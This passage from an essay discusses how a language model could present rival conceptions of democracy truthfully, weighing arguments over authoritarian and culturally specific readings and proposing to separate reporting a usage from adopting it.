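The hardest dispute is over which conceptions belong on the list of rivals. One side holds that authoritarian uses of "democracy" are misunderstandings or propaganda, and that a truthful model shouldn't offer them as equal options. Brunkert (2022) notes in *Overselling democracy claiming legitimacy* that more than 90% of the world's constitutions claim democratic rule, and a word that fits every government can't help anyone tell them apart. Welzel and Kirsch argue that authoritarian readings also help undemocratic governments survive by making them seem legitimate. A model that repeated such a reading to millions of people could add to that effect.

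On this view, the people who lose most are those living under such governments. Anderson (2020), in *Linguistic Hijacking*, argues that powerful groups can change a political word's meaning by misusing it until enough people copy them. Anderson's main example is "racist", but the argument extends to a government that controls the press. Morgan (2024), in *Hermeneutical disarmament*, describes how changes in a word's meaning can leave people less able to understand or communicate their experiences. If "democracy" came to mean good service by wise rulers, a dissident would lose the simplest way to say what the country lacks.

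The survey experiment by Chu and colleagues partly supports this side. They found little evidence that people had adopted an authoritarian redefinition of democracy, even in Egypt and Thailand, according to the University of Oxford's *New study reveals global consensus* (2024). In those countries, a model that presents the authoritarian reading as local usage could be repeating the government's view rather than the public's. But the experiment didn't cover China, where Lu and Shi found that most people held the guardianship view.

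The reply is that Welzel and Kirsch, in calling these readings misunderstandings, assume a liberal standard that others reject. Democracy is also older than liberalism, and the ancient Athenians chose most of their officials by lot. Anderson concedes that calling a use hijacking always depends on a background theory, but adds that disagreement doesn't mean there is no fact of the matter. People who used "democracy" to mean direct participation could equally accuse Cold War governments of hijacking the word to mean elections.

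The other side holds that a model that treats the liberal reading as neutral judges all other traditions by liberal standards. The Chinese government makes this argument in its white paper, but it is more persuasive when it doesn't come from a government defending itself. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, warns of concept collapse, or treating political ideas from different societies as equivalent although they belong to different institutions, moral vocabularies or histories. Examples include the Wolof *demokaraasi* and the Arabic *shura*. Zaghouani expects a model trained on English parliamentary debates to misread Arabic arguments based on *shura*, because the word carries a religious and communal authority that "deliberation" lacks.

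Zaghouani's paper offers a framework but reports no test of this prediction. It also compares concept collapse to "concept stretching", the political scientist Giovanni Sartori's term for applying a category so widely that it stops distinguishing things. That comparison also supports the first side, because calling both an elected government and an unelected council "democratic" stretches the concept, whichever culture the council belongs to.

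A stronger reply is that even if the liberal reading is not neutral, the other readings need not all be equally good. The white paper, in the text held by "The World and Japan" Database (2021), says that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic. But nobody can learn what those people think if they risk punishment for answering no. The white paper's own standards also include whether the exercise of power is "genuinely subject to public scrutiny and checks", so a critic can test the government against that standard without relying on the liberal one.

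Counting supporters won't settle which viewpoints belong on the list either, because the result depends on whom researchers ask. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Guardianship would meet the second condition in China, but perhaps not in a sample of Americans. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and none set a separate list of viewpoints for each country or subgroup.

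### Reporting a usage and adopting it

Both sides can accept some of the same answers if the model separates reporting a usage from adopting it. "The Chinese government calls its system democratic because it says the Party consults the people and serves their interests" reports how the government uses the word, and is true whether or not the system is democratic. "China is a whole-process people's democracy" adopts the government's usage. A truthful model can write the first sentence without accepting the second, and its account of Chinese politics would be worse if it left the government's usage out.

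Reporting conceptions can still mislead readers, because giving each one a tidy paragraph makes them all look equally well supported. The model should also include who holds each conception, what would count as failing to meet it, and what its critics say. If nothing could count as failing, the model should label the usage a slogan and leave it off the list.

Zaghouani recommends separating factual verification, rhetorical analysis and normative judgement because each needs different evidence. In the electoral reform example, who appoints the associations' leaders is a factual matter, what the government means by calling the plan democratic is a matter of rhetoric, and whether 20 unelected members are acceptable is a normative judgement. If the government appointed the leaders, the plan would look bad under the egalitarian and participatory conceptions too, so the choice of definition would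 matter much less.

A researcher can measure whether a model adopts a reading of democracy by checking how often it attributes that reading to someone. Suppose a model presents both the guardianship and electoral readings in 100 answers, and attributes the guardianship reading to its supporters in 95 of them but the electoral reading in only 10. The model has mostly reported the guardianship reading and adopted the electoral one. Its answers fail the standard of presenting rivals, because readers see one reading as an opinion and the other as a fact. They could pass the standard of one defended definition, but only if they also explained why citizens should be able to vote out their rulers.
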